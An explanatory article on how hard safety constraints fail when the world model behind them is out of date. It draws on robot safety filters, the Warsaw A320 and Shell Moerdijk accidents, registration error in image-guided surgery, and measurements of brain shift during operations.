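# Hard safety constraints built on an out-of-date model of the world: how they fail, and how to detect, bound and correct the error

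## What a hard constraint takes for granted about the world

A hard constraint is a rule that blocks an action no matter what the agent would gain by taking it. Engineers write such rules where a mistake would be irreversible or very expensive. For example, a surgical robot must not cut a nerve, and a software agent must not delete a company's live records. The agent, which chooses and carries out the actions, can be a robot, a program, or a surgeon whose hand a robot guides.

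The software that enforces the rule needs some description of where the nerve lies or which records are live. This description is the world model, the stored or learned account of the environment that a system uses to decide what is safe. It can be a scan from the day before an operation, a floor plan, a table of file owners or a neural network that predicts what a camera will show next. AI researchers usually mean the neural network. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) defines a world model as an internal representation that a system uses to interpret its environment and anticipate how it may evolve. A scan doesn't predict changes, but a constraint can depend on it just as much.

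A world model is stale if it was correct when recorded but no longer matches the world. An agent working from a stale model can obey its constraint exactly and still cause the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

This is an old problem in software engineering. Jackson, in *The meaning of requirements*, points out that requirements concern the environment where a machine will work, and only indirectly the machine. For a lift controller, that environment includes the floors the lift serves. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, bases a general account of accidents on the same separation between a machine and its environment. A controller, human or computer, chooses its actions using a "process model" of the system it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Accidents can happen when the process model doesn't match the system's real state, either because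 the model was wrong from the start or because the feedback was wrong, missing or late.

### The check and the harm

A designer can write most hard constraints in the form

h(x, m, a) ≥ 0

where x is the agent's own state (for a tool, the position of its tip), m is the world model and a is the action that the agent proposes. The function h measures how much room the action would leave. The enforcing software computes h and lets the action through if the result is zero or more, so the boundary between allowed and forbidden lies where h equals zero. Harm depends on the actual world, w. The designer wants h(x, w, a) ≥ 0, and no software can compute that, because records and sensors supply only m.

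Take a tool that advances in a straight line towards a nerve and must stop 2 mm short of it. A scan puts the near surface of the nerve 50 mm along the line. With the tip at x and a proposed advance of a, both in millimetres, the constraint is

h = 48 − (x + a) ≥ 0

and the tip can go as far as the 48 mm mark.

Suppose the nerve has moved 5 mm towards the tool since the scan. Its surface is now at 45 mm, but the software still stops the tip at 48 mm, so the tip can go 3 mm past the surface. Because h never drops below zero, the log shows no violation. If the nerve has instead moved 5 mm away, the tip stops 7 mm short of it. That distance includes the 2 mm clearance the designer asked for and 5 mm of tissue that the tool could have entered safely.

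A false permission is an action that the constraint allows although it is now dangerous. In that case, h is at least zero when the software computes it from m, but below zero for the real world w. A false refusal is an action that the constraint blocks although it is now safe. The clearance absorbs some of the error, so a nerve that had moved only 1 mm towards the tool would have lost half its clearance but would not have been harmed.

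False permissions are hard to catch because everything downstream of the model looks normal. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calls them silent failures and gives the example of a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. With a quarter-second delay, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a 0.2 m margin, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop. If it can confirm only 0.8 m of clear floor, the software should block the movement. But if the software relies on an old map that shows the aisle empty, the same correct calculation permits it. Or's definition also covers actions that the software approves on evidence too weak to justify them, even if nothing goes wrong, so approving a tool movement that misses a nerve only by luck is also a failure. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, similarly argue that a passed check shows only that the action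 satisfied one representation, on particular evidence, at a particular time.

False refusals are easier to notice, since somebody is usually waiting for the blocked action. Most cause only a delay, but some kill people. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, flying faster than normal because the tower had warned of wind shear. To make sure the aircraft was on the ground, its software kept the thrust reversers shut until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed. The aircraft touched down on its right wheels only, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, 1,525 m down a 2,800 m runway, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The reversers and the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help the aircraft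 brake, began to work only then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list failing to give a command that safety requires, as well as giving an unsafe one, among the ways a controller can cause an accident.

### Three ways to enforce a constraint

The usual hard constraint in surgery is the virtual fixture, a software limit on a robot's motion that engineers also call an active constraint. The surgeon holds the tool or a remote handle, and the robot pushes back when the tool reaches the edge of a forbidden region. *Touching the tumor boundary* (2025) gives two commercial examples, the Mako robot, which limits how deep a saw can cut in a knee replacement, and the ROSA One, which helps neurosurgeons hold a trajectory. The forbidden region comes from medical images. *SlicerROS2*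 (2025) describes software that first locates the critical anatomy by registration, the calculation that aligns an image with the patient's body, and then computes the distance from the tool to that anatomy's surface. Some of the earliest work was on bone, and Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* calls orthopaedic surgery an "uncharacteristically rigid environment". Soft tissue is harder to work with because it shifts and changes shape during surgery.

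A safety filter is software that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if it breaks a constraint. One common design finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one, often with a control barrier function, a formula that is positive in safe states. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, study a design for robots that work from camera images. A learned world model predicts the next state, and a second learned function estimates the worst safety score the robot would get from that state on if it did its best to stay safe. The robot's ordinary controller acts while this value is above a set threshold, and a controller trained only for safety takes over when it falls below. Errors in the world model carry over into the value, so the filter can be overconfident and permit unsafe actions, or too strict and refuse safe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety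 Filters for World Models* (2026) adds that a filter of this type can distinguish only situations that its learned representation encodes differently, and that a safety certificate for the representation does not automatically certify the real system.

Permission rules set out what an agent may do, such as which records it may delete, which rooms it may enter and which payments need a person's approval. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* groups such rules under "action", as questions about delegated authority, approval and when a system must stop, and treats the validity of a learned environment as a separate object of oversight. In practice the two overlap, because a rule against deleting anything in the "live" folder protects the company's records only while they are kept there. Permission rules also don't measure how close an agent is to the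 boundary. In the formula, h takes just two values, one for allowed and one for forbidden, so no value corresponds to being 2 mm short of it.

### Listing what the constraint assumes

Whoever builds or approves a constraint should begin by writing down what it assumes. Lecture slides from MIT describe a way to do this, which is to state the critical property (R), the assumptions about the environment (A) and the specification (S), then check that A and S together imply R. For the nerve, R is that the tool never touches it, S is that the tip stops 2 mm before the recorded surface, and A is that the real surface is less than 2 mm closer than recorded. Without A, S does not imply R. If the check fails, the slides suggest lowering the goal, fixing the design or choosing to "rely on more". Relying on more is the easiest option on paper, but it adds assumptions that can become outdated.

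The system rarely contains a list of the assumptions behind a constraint. Zou notes that operational assumptions and safety constraints often remain outside a learned world model, so people have to write them out. Five kinds of assumption cover most constraints.

| Assumption | How it changes | Whether the agent's own actions change it |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of things | Gradually, as tissue sags; suddenly, when someone moves a chair | Often, by cutting, pushing or pulling |
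| Identity of named objects | Suddenly, when someone swaps, renames or replaces one | Sometimes, when the agent does the swapping |
| How the world responds to actions | Gradually with wear; suddenly on a wet floor | Often, for instance by picking up a load |
| The sensors' frame of reference | Gradually through drift; suddenly after a knock | Yes, if the agent carries or bumps the sensor |
| What counts as harm | Gradually as uses change; suddenly when a person walks in | Yes, when the agent's task or load changes |

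Positions are the easiest of these to measure, but small errors in them can matter a good deal. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) ran a safety filter on simulated robot arms whose controllers turn images and instructions into movements. With exact knowledge of every object's position, the filter raised one controller's share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on the LIBERO-Spatial set of tabletop tasks. A median position error of 3.18 mm wiped out 70% of that gain. On a second set, LIBERO-10, the same error removed 34% of the gain, but the result was too noisy to distinguish from no loss. The filter was supposed to flag any object the robot had pushed more than 5 mm. Part of the damage occurred because a large enough error made an object appear to have moved that far already, so the filter could flag nothing new. When Bolla replaced the artificial errors with a program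 that estimated positions from camera images, this happened at a quarter of all decisions.

Errors about identity are different, because a restriction may apply to one object while the record points to another. Tsai and colleagues imagine a household robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, somebody asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. Its task log may well list the cloth as cleaned, although the folded cloth still holds paint, and two more like it may be on the counter. The ban on using the dirty cloth has to apply to that cloth until somebody or something has checked it.

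A constraint also assumes how the world will respond, for example how far a vehicle rolls after braking. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With the existing filters they tested, the car hit an obstacle. In Bolla's simulations on LIBERO-10, the filter picked a safe action in 64 to 69% of the difficult cases when friction was off by 10%, compared with 82% when position was off by 9.42 mm. An agent can cause such a change in how the world responds just by lifting something. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, as planned, but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. Software that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

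If the sensors' frame of reference slips, every position becomes wrong together. For example, if somebody knocks the marker that a surgical system uses to take its bearings, the recorded nerve, the vessels around it and the boundary all shift by the same amount relative to the patient. Their positions relative to one another don't change, so a consistency check among them finds no error. The frame of reference also includes time. Cao and Bansal tested a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, supplying camera images that were ten control steps old, or about two-thirds of a second. With this delay, the existing filters saved far fewer of the throws that were going to miss.

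Whether an action is harmful depends on context. Tsai and colleagues describe one filter that restricted a robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. They also report on CORE, a system that works out safety rules for a four-legged robot from its camera images. In 30 trials, its remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The sample is small, but it suggests that stricter enforcement would have helped little there.

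### Stale, or something else

A constraint can fail to prevent harm without being out of date. An agent may evade it by acting through a route that the check does not cover, such as a second tool that can delete the same records. Even a perfect world model would not prevent this, and the remedies have little in common with those for a stale constraint. Tsai and colleagues assume that the robot's other components cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and say that a mechanism compromised by an attacker needs a separate security analysis.

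An agent can also lose a constraint from memory. Tsai and colleagues note that robots that keep a memory of their task may summarise or delete a fact once it stops helping with the current job. Software agents on long runs can drop rules similarly. Observing the world again would not restore the rule. Tsai and colleagues propose storing each restriction with the object it concerns and the evidence that would justify lifting it, and retrieving it even when the current task gives no reason to.

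Other constraints are wrong from the start. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex setting. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot checks only the clearance between its arm and the pitcher, it can pull the pitcher off the table without touching it. Measuring the clearance again, even more precisely, would not help, because the check ignores the cord. The A320's rule was also wrong from the start. The landing gear readings were current, but the rule wrongly treated two compressed shock absorbers as equivalent to being on the ground.

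The explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, involved an outdated assumption that the catalyst in a reactor would not react with ethylbenzene. Operators routinely warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene after each change of catalyst. KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk* reports that a 1977 test at 130°C found no reaction with the catalyst then in use. The formulation later changed, and nobody repeated the test. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, reports that the new catalyst contained more active metal in oxidised form and that the supplier had not explicitly told the plant of the change. On 3 June 2014, the new catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene, and gas began to build up.

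A hard constraint, an automatic trip, then made matters worse. It was designed to close the gas vent whenever the liquid in a separator rose too high, to keep liquid out of the flare that burned off waste gas. The trip closed the vent, nobody reset it when the level fell, and the gas could not escape. The reactor exploded and two people were injured. Leveson, who holds that most accidents follow changes in the assumptions behind a safety design, notes that the protective devices worked as designed. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell plants, so the company had evidence against the 1977 result before the restart at Moerdijk.

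## Measuring the error at the start: registration in image-guided surgery

A world model can be wrong from the start, before anything has changed. A scan may show a nerve accurately, but the software must also align the scan with the patient in the operating room. An error in this alignment, called registration, shifts every boundary drawn on the scan. Surgeons and engineers have worked on this error since the 1980s, and two formulas now predict its average size. However, the accuracy figure that many systems display after registration gives almost no information about the error where the tool will cut.

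### Aligning a scan with a patient

Registration compares positions in the scan with positions in the operating room and finds the movement that aligns the two. For the head, engineers usually treat this movement as rigid, meaning a rotation plus a shift, with no stretching or bending.

*Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* (Mongen and Willems, 2019) describes the routine at two Dutch hospitals. The day before surgery, staff stick five to seven markers on the patient's scalp and take an MRI scan, and somebody picks out each marker in the images. In the operating room, staff clamp the head still and touch each marker with a pointer that the navigation system tracks. Engineers call such markers fiducials. The word also covers natural landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, that somebody locates in both the image and the patient.

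The software now has two lists of the same points. It moves each list so that its centroid, or average position, sits at zero. Next it finds the rotation that minimizes the sum of squared distances between paired points. Last, it calculates the shift from one centroid to the other. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, gives the whole calculation in six lines of code. The software then applies the same rotation and shift to everything else in the scan, including the nerve and any virtual fixture around it.

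Some teams match surfaces instead of using markers. The user traces the patient's face with a pointer or a laser, and the software adjusts the alignment step by step until the traced points lie as close as possible to the skin in the scan. This avoids the cost of markers and an extra scan, but no traced point has a known corresponding point in the image.

Every step can add error. The person marking the image may miss a marker's centre by a fraction of a millimetre, and the pointer may press the skin aside. Mongen and Willems note that a patient's face changes shape under anaesthesia, as the muscles relax and tubes go into the nose and throat. Tracking cameras also add error, and for some optical systems the error along the line of sight is about three times the error across it (Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues, 2021, *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*).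 A badly calibrated pointer adds the same error to every fiducial.

Markers screwed into the skull avoid the problem of moving skin. Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, conclude that these invasive markers are still the gold standard, although they have to be placed in the bone under local anaesthetic before the scan.

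### Three kinds of error

Until the early 1990s, engineers described registration accuracy with a jumble of terms such as "shift error" and "alignment error", which had no agreed definitions. In 1993 a group at Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, proposed three terms that are now standard:

- Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a fiducial's true position and the position somebody recorded for it. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody knows the true position.
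- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the mismatch left at the fiducials after registration. The software takes the distance between each pair of matched points, squares it, averages the squares and takes the square root. It has all the numbers it needs, so it can display the result.
- Target registration error (TRE) is the mismatch at a point that the calculation did not use, such as the nerve.

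The error that matters for a constraint is TRE, the gap between where the software places the nerve and where the nerve really is. SciKit-Surgery's *Fiducial Registration Tutorial* notes that in practice nobody can know the actual TRE during an operation. Researchers measure it in simulations, or in experiments with a second source of images.

### Predicting the error at the target

Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, worked out how large TRE should be on average. With E standing for the average over many registrations with the same set-up, the two standard formulas from their work in 1998 are:

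E[FRE²] = (1 − 2/N) · E[FLE²]

E[TRE²] ≈ (E[FLE²] / N) · (1 + ⅓ · (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²))

N is the number of fiducials. The subscripts refer to the three principal axes, which are perpendicular lines through the centroid of the fiducials, aligned with the directions in which the fiducials are most and least spread out. For each axis, d is the target's distance and f is the fiducials' root-mean-square distance from that axis. FLE here combines the errors in the image and on the patient, so an error of 0.7 mm in each gives an FLE of about 1 mm.

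The FRE formula comes from counting the components of the error. Each fiducial's error has three, so N fiducials have 3N. The software adjusts six numbers to improve the fit, three for the rotation and three for the shift, and these absorb six components. The other 3N − 6 remain visible as mismatch, and their share of the total is (3N − 6)/3N, or 1 − 2/N, regardless of where the fiducials are.

They matter a great deal for TRE. Take four fiducials and an FLE of 1 mm:

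| Target | d/f on each axis | Expected FRE | Expected TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centroid of the fiducials | 0 | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm |
| Further out | 2 | 0.71 mm | 1.12 mm |
| Further still | 4 | 0.71 mm | 2.06 mm |

At d/f = 2, for example, the bracket is 1 + ⅓ × (4 + 4 + 4) = 5. Dividing by N gives 1.25, and the square root is 1.12 mm. The expected FRE is the same in every row, so a surgeon could not tell from it that the error at the target had quadrupled.

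In a real head, moving the markers could cause the change. Suppose four markers are spread evenly in all directions with f = 40 mm, and the target is 98 mm from their centroid, giving an expected TRE of 1.12 mm. If the team clusters the markers so that f is only 20 mm, the expected TRE at the same target rises to 2.06 mm. The worst arrangement is a straight line, because the software can't determine how far the head has turned about that line. The markers' distance from the line is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Thompson and colleagues note that a line of markers can produce a low FRE and an extreme TRE.

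The Vanderbilt group used the formula to advise surgeons to use more fiducials, spread them widely, avoid straight lines and centre them on the target. Using more fiducials makes the displayed number, the FRE, look worse. Going from four to ten raises the expected FRE from 0.71 to 0.89 mm but cuts the expected TRE at the centroid from 0.50 to 0.32 mm.

Engineers can still use FRE to estimate FLE. They set up a system as a hospital would use it, register many times, average FRE² and solve the first formula for FLE. With four fiducials, an average FRE² of 0.5 mm² implies an FLE of 1 mm, which they can put into the TRE formula for any target. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) explains when such an estimate applies to new patients. If the markers sit in bone, the error depends almost entirely on how well the system locates them, so measurements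 on dummies or earlier patients should predict it. The prediction is less reliable for markers on skin, because skin moves differently on each patient.

### Why a small FRE is no reassurance

Although both formulas depend on FLE, a patient with a lower FRE than usual will not necessarily have a lower TRE. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proves that, for a given system with a given level of normally distributed localization error, TRE is statistically independent of FRE and of every other measure of how well the fiducials fit. The proof is first-order, meaning that it treats the errors as small.

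This is because TRE comes from the six components of error that the fit absorbed, as counted above, while FRE comes from the remaining components. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction, the remaining components are statistically independent of the absorbed ones. An unusually low FRE in one patient is therefore no evidence that the TRE is low.

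Fitzpatrick also simulated the problem without the first-order approximation. In one simulation, with four fiducials on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm, the correlation between FRE and TRE over 100,000 registrations was 0.004. Fitzpatrick advises surgeons never to treat a lower FRE than usual as a reason to cut closer than usual to an artery.

This result depends on the level of error being fixed. When Fitzpatrick plotted simulations with FLEs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 together, FRE and TRE appeared to rise together, because a larger FLE increases both. Average FRE can therefore help to compare two systems that use the same number of fiducials. If a single system's FLE varied a lot between patients, FRE would also give some information about TRE, though probably not much with only a handful of markers.

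Other researchers relaxed the remaining assumptions. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2011), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, allowed the localization error to differ between fiducials and between directions. The independence still holds to first order if the software weights each fiducial optimally for its error. Commercial systems weight all fiducials equally, and the correlation was negligible in simulations of that case. Shamir and Joskowicz (2011), in *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, used a different mathematical approach and again found no correlation for types of FLE they consider realistic, whatever the distribution of its size. For these types of error, the TRE formula's predictions were also uncorrelated with the actual TRE. The formula is useful for designing a system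 and placing markers, but not for identifying patients whose registration has gone badly.

Thompson and colleagues built a teaching program, SciKit-SurgeryFRED, that lets anyone repeat the test. The user clicks on a brain image to place markers, and the program adds random errors and reports both FRE and the actual TRE. They ran 205 registrations with errors equal in all directions, 213 with errors three times as large in one direction, and 201 with an extra error shared by all the markers. None of the three sets showed a significant relationship between FRE and TRE. The TRE predicted by the 1998 formula was significantly related to the actual TRE, helped by the program's access to the true level of FLE.

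This is weaker support for the 2009 result than it looks, because the program does not hold the system fixed. It draws a new level of FLE for each target, anywhere from 0.5 to 5 pixels, and users add markers as they go. A larger FLE raises both FRE and TRE, while an extra marker raises FRE and lowers TRE, so the two effects can partly cancel in the pooled data. The registrations also overlap, since a user who places ten markers for one target produces eight results from largely the same clicks. A modest correlation could easily go undetected in about 200 such results. The study does show that FRE was a poor guide to TRE even when the conditions varied a good deal, which is closer to ordinary use than a simulation with everything fixed.

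There is also a little evidence from patients. Mongen and Willems placed an extra marker near the planned entry point, left it out of the registration and measured the error there. In seven patients, the navigation system also estimated its own accuracy. That estimate explained 4% of the variation in the measured error, which is not statistically significant. With only seven patients, though, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant, so this result alone could not rule out a useful estimate. The result does agree with the theory and with earlier clinical reports that Mongen and Willems cite.

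### Faults that FRE reveals and faults it misses

A gross fault does usually show in FRE. If a marker has slipped a centimetre since the scan, no rotation and shift will fit all the points well, and FRE will be far above its normal level. This doesn't conflict with the 2009 proof, which covers only ordinary random error, not a slipped marker. Fitzpatrick's slides show a demonstration on a dummy head with four markers. When a nurse deliberately recorded one in the wrong place, FRE was large and the region with an error below a millimetre was small. After the nurse re-recorded it correctly, FRE fell and the region grew.

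So a very large FRE is a good reason to stop and check. A normal FRE shows only that nothing has gone badly wrong with the fit, and an unusually small FRE is no more reassuring than a normal one.

Some systems highlight the fiducial with the largest mismatch, which a user may take as a hint to delete it. In Fitzpatrick's simulations, deleting the worst-fitting fiducial lowered the average FRE but raised the average TRE, because the registration used one fewer fiducial and the deleted one was often no worse than the rest. Locating the fiducial again is safer than deleting it, unless the team knows that it has moved.

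The mismatch at an individual fiducial can also mislead. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer found that registration is generally least accurate near the fiducials that line up best. A fiducial far from the others strongly influences the fitted rotation, so the fit closely matches its recorded position, including any error in that position. A user who checks the alignment at that fiducial would see an excellent match in one of the places where registration is least accurate.

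FRE also misses any error that all the fiducials share. If a bent pointer records every marker 2 mm too far to the left, the software shifts the whole scan 2 mm to the left. The markers fit as well as before, but the nerve on the scan and its boundary are 2 mm out of place. Thompson and colleagues tested a small version of this by adding the same random offset, up to half a pixel in each direction, to all the markers in a registration. Average TRE rose, but FRE stayed about the same. Estimating FLE from repeated FRE measurements also misses shared errors, so a system with such an error can pass a careful laboratory test that uses only the fiducials.

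### Accuracy in real sinus operations

The sinuses are a good place to compare theory with practice. The bones around them keep their shape between the scan and the operation, and a surgeon can touch a bony wall with an instrument and see where the system puts the tip. The sinuses are also close to the eyes and the brain. *Fusion of augmented reality imaging with the endoscopic view* reports a general consensus that TRE must be below 2 mm for navigation through the nose to the base of the skull, but says that existing systems do not achieve this consistently.

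Allen, Talmadge and Citardi (2024), in *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, measured TRE at 98 points in 20 patients. During each operation, the surgeon rested an instrument against one or more bony structures and saved a snapshot. Later, the researchers replayed the system's logs, placed a sphere at the recorded tip position and enlarged it until it touched the bone in the scan. They used the sphere's radius as their measure of TRE.

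The mean error was 0.93 mm, with a range of 0.5 to 3 mm, and 80% of the measurements were 1 mm or less. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) reports that this was better than many surgeons expected. But the largest errors would have used up the whole 2 mm clearance around the nerve in the earlier example if they were in the wrong direction.

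The mean error was clearly lower when an attending surgeon had done the registration (0.81 mm) than when a trainee had (1.5 mm). Trainees had collected slightly more points, but the difference was not significant. The size of the gap in error is uncertain because only 20 of the measurements came from trainees' registrations, but Allen and colleagues report that earlier work also found a gap. Citardi told UTHealth Houston that the person who does the registration is often the least experienced in the room.

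The 1998 formulas do not apply directly, because this system matches surfaces, but they still give a useful comparison. Each registration used an average of 276 points. If those had been paired fiducials with independent errors of 2 mm each, the expected TRE would have been 0.12 mm at their centroid and 0.27 mm at d/f = 2. Traced surface points constrain the alignment less than paired ones, so the true prediction would be higher. Even so, the mean was 0.93 mm, which suggests that much of the error did not average out. Possible causes include pressure that pushes the skin inwards over a wide area and disturbance of the magnetic field used for tracking, and collecting more points would not remove errors of either kind.

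Part of the gap may come from the measurement. Radii came in steps of 0.5 mm, and 0.5 mm was the smallest value recorded. The system tracks the centre of the instrument's tip, and the usual probe was 1.4 mm wide, so part of a small reading could be the thickness of the probe. The method could also underestimate the error, because a sphere that grows until it touches the nearest bone measures only the error towards that bone. If the recorded tip had slid 2 mm along a flat wall, the measured error would have been almost zero. The surgeons reduced this problem by resting the tip against two or three structures where they could. Mongen and Willems make the same objection to a common check in brain surgery, in which the surgeon touches the scalp and looks at the distance to the skin in the scan.

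Results elsewhere vary with the registration method. Fitzpatrick reports a mean error below 1 mm with markers fixed in the skull, in a mid-1990s trial of 102 patients. Two decades later, Mongen and Willems tested two other methods on the same 11 patients, measuring the error at the scalp, and found 2.49 mm with adhesive markers and 5.35 mm with surface matching. In four of these patients they used an option meant to improve the surface match, and the error grew by another millimetre on average. Their target was a sticker on movable skin, which adds some error to all their figures but can't explain why surface matching did so much worse than adhesive markers on the same target.

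Whether these errors are acceptable depends on the operation. Taleb and colleagues give a limit of 2 mm for needle procedures in the brain and 0.5 mm for drilling a path to implant a hearing device in the inner ear. A mean error of 0.93 mm would be within the first limit but above the second.

### Testing near the boundary

A model can fit well at the points used to align it and still be wrong at the boundary. The fit may have absorbed the error, the fiducials may all share it, or the boundary may be so far away that a small rotation error causes a large displacement there. The same problems can occur outside surgery. If a warehouse robot aligns its floor plan using reflectors near the entrance, a rotation error of half a degree may be hard to notice there, but it shifts the edge of a forbidden zone 40 m down the aisle by 35 cm.

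The remedy is to test at points that the fit did not use, as recent engineering papers routinely do. *LARK* (2026), on a low-cost tracking system for surgery, calculates the rotation and shift from one set of points and measures the error on another. But leaving the test points out of the fit does not catch every error. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, on navigation for spinal surgery, mounts five fiducials and three separate targets on the same frame. This is a fair test of how well the system locates the frame, but it can't show whether the frame has moved relative to the spine.

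The surgeon can touch several landmarks and compare each one with the scan. Mongen and Willems regard this as the only sensible way to judge accuracy in an individual patient, and warn that a good match at the surface may not hold deeper in the head. The best landmarks are on different sides of the protected structure and as near to it as the surgeon can safely reach. The surgeon also needs to be able to recognise them without the navigation system, or the check will repeat the system's error.

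Whoever approves a constraint should therefore ask for errors measured near the boundary, on points left out of the fit, and with registration done by the staff who will do it in practice. The result should also include the time of the check, because it describes the patient at that moment, and tissue can move as soon as the surgeon starts to cut.

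## Measuring how the error grows: tissue that moves during surgery

An accurate registration can be out of date within an hour. Registration treats the head as rigid, but the brain changes shape once a surgeon opens the skull. *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors* (Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues, 2021) defines brain shift as any physical, surgical or biological factor that breaks this rigid-body assumption, so that the anatomy is no longer where the system shows it. The term usually means movement of brain tissue during an operation, which makes the preoperative scan out of date. *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection Surgery* (Bayer, Maier and colleagues, 2017) mentions a 1986 description of brain shift by a team that placed small steel balls along the planned route into the brain and saw them move.

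### Why the brain moves

To reach a tumour, the surgeon removes a piece of skull and cuts through the dura, the tough membrane underneath. The fluid around the brain drains, the pressure falls, and the brain usually sinks under its own weight. Sometimes it swells and bulges out of the opening instead. Removing the tumour leaves a cavity, and the tissue above can collapse into it. Deeper tissue, relieved of the weight, can expand towards the surgeon.

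The surgical team causes some of this movement on purpose. In *Measurement of Intraoperative Brain Surface Deformation Under a Craniotomy*, Maurer, Hill and colleagues describe the usual ways to lower the pressure inside the skull before an operation. Doctors give steroids to reduce inflammation and the drug mannitol to draw water out of the brain. They may also drain fluid, adjust the patient's breathing to reduce the volume of blood in the brain, or tilt the bed. All of these can change the brain's volume after the scan.

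Gravity moves the brain very little while the skull is closed. When Maurer and colleagues scanned two patients lying face up and then face down, the brain moved less than 1 mm relative to the skull. The sample is small, but the same team found several times as much movement after surgeons opened the dura. Most of the movement therefore comes from the operation, so a surgical robot that enforces a boundary from the preoperative scan helps make that scan inaccurate.

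### Brain and bone in the same patients

Maurer and colleagues took measurements on 21 patients at Vanderbilt University between September 1996 and May 1997. The fiducials sat on posts fixed in the skull, so the registration was about as good as surgeons could get. After opening the skull, the surgeon touched an average of 56 points on the exposed surface with a tracked probe, and the software calculated each point's distance from the same surface in the MRI scan. The surgeon did this once on the dura and twice on the brain. The team had not yet removed any tumour, because it was first using electrical stimulation to find the areas that control speech and movement.

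Just before each set of measurements, the surgeon also touched the bone around the opening. Bone should not have moved since the scan, so a mismatch there would mean that the registration was poor or that the head had slipped in its clamp. In two patients the mismatch was more than 1.5 mm, and the researchers left them out of the results. The other 19 gave these averages:

| Surface | Time after the dura measurement | Average distance from the scan |
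|---|---|---|
| Skull at the edge of the opening | Before each set | 0.7 to 0.8 mm |
| Dura | – | 1.2 mm, sinking |
| Brain, first measurement | 53 minutes | 4.4 mm, sinking |
| Brain, second measurement | 98 minutes | 5.6 mm, sinking |

The scan still matched the bone to within a millimetre, so most of the 4.4 and 5.6 mm must be real movement of the brain. The true figures are probably higher, because the software measured the distance to the nearest point on the scanned surface, which may not have been the same piece of tissue. It therefore largely missed sideways movement.

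The movement also varied widely within a single opening, which the average doesn't show. In a typical patient the surface sank into a bowl shape, deepest near the middle and almost unchanged at the edges. In 10 of the 19 patients, a tenth of the points had sunk by more than 10 mm by the second measurement. In three patients the surface bulged outwards at the lowest edge of the opening while much of the rest sank. A boundary drawn on the scan could therefore be off by a centimetre in the middle of the opening but nearly correct at its edges.

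As Maurer and colleagues point out, the standard measures of registration and tracking error don't detect brain deformation, because the fiducials were in the skull, which had not moved.

Errors are similarly small for bone elsewhere in the body. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography-Based Navigation with Augmented Reality for Lateral Approaches*, a study of spinal surgery, reports a mean target registration error of 0.84 mm. That figure measures accuracy at registration, so the skull measurements are better evidence that bone stays in place.

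### How the shift changes during an operation

Maurer and colleagues stopped measuring before the tumour came out. *Serial Intraoperative MR Imaging of Brain Shift* (Nabavi, Black and colleagues, 2001) followed 25 patients through whole operations at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The surgeons worked inside an open MRI scanner, so the team could scan each patient at least four times without moving them. For each stage, the team found each patient's largest shift on the surface of the exposed half of the brain and averaged these across patients.

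| Tumour volume | Patients | After opening the dura | After removing the tumour | After closing the dura |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 ml | 6 | 12.7 mm | 21.1 mm | 11.6 mm |
| 15 to 40 ml | 13 | 15.8 mm | 23.8 mm | 12.7 mm |
| 40 ml or more | 6 | 19.0 mm | 37.6 mm | 11.8 mm |

These numbers are much larger than Maurer's because they are maximums and include the inward collapse of the cavity's edges. The largest single shift was about 5 cm. The scan slices were 2.5 mm thick, which limited precision, but that limit is small compared with the shifts.

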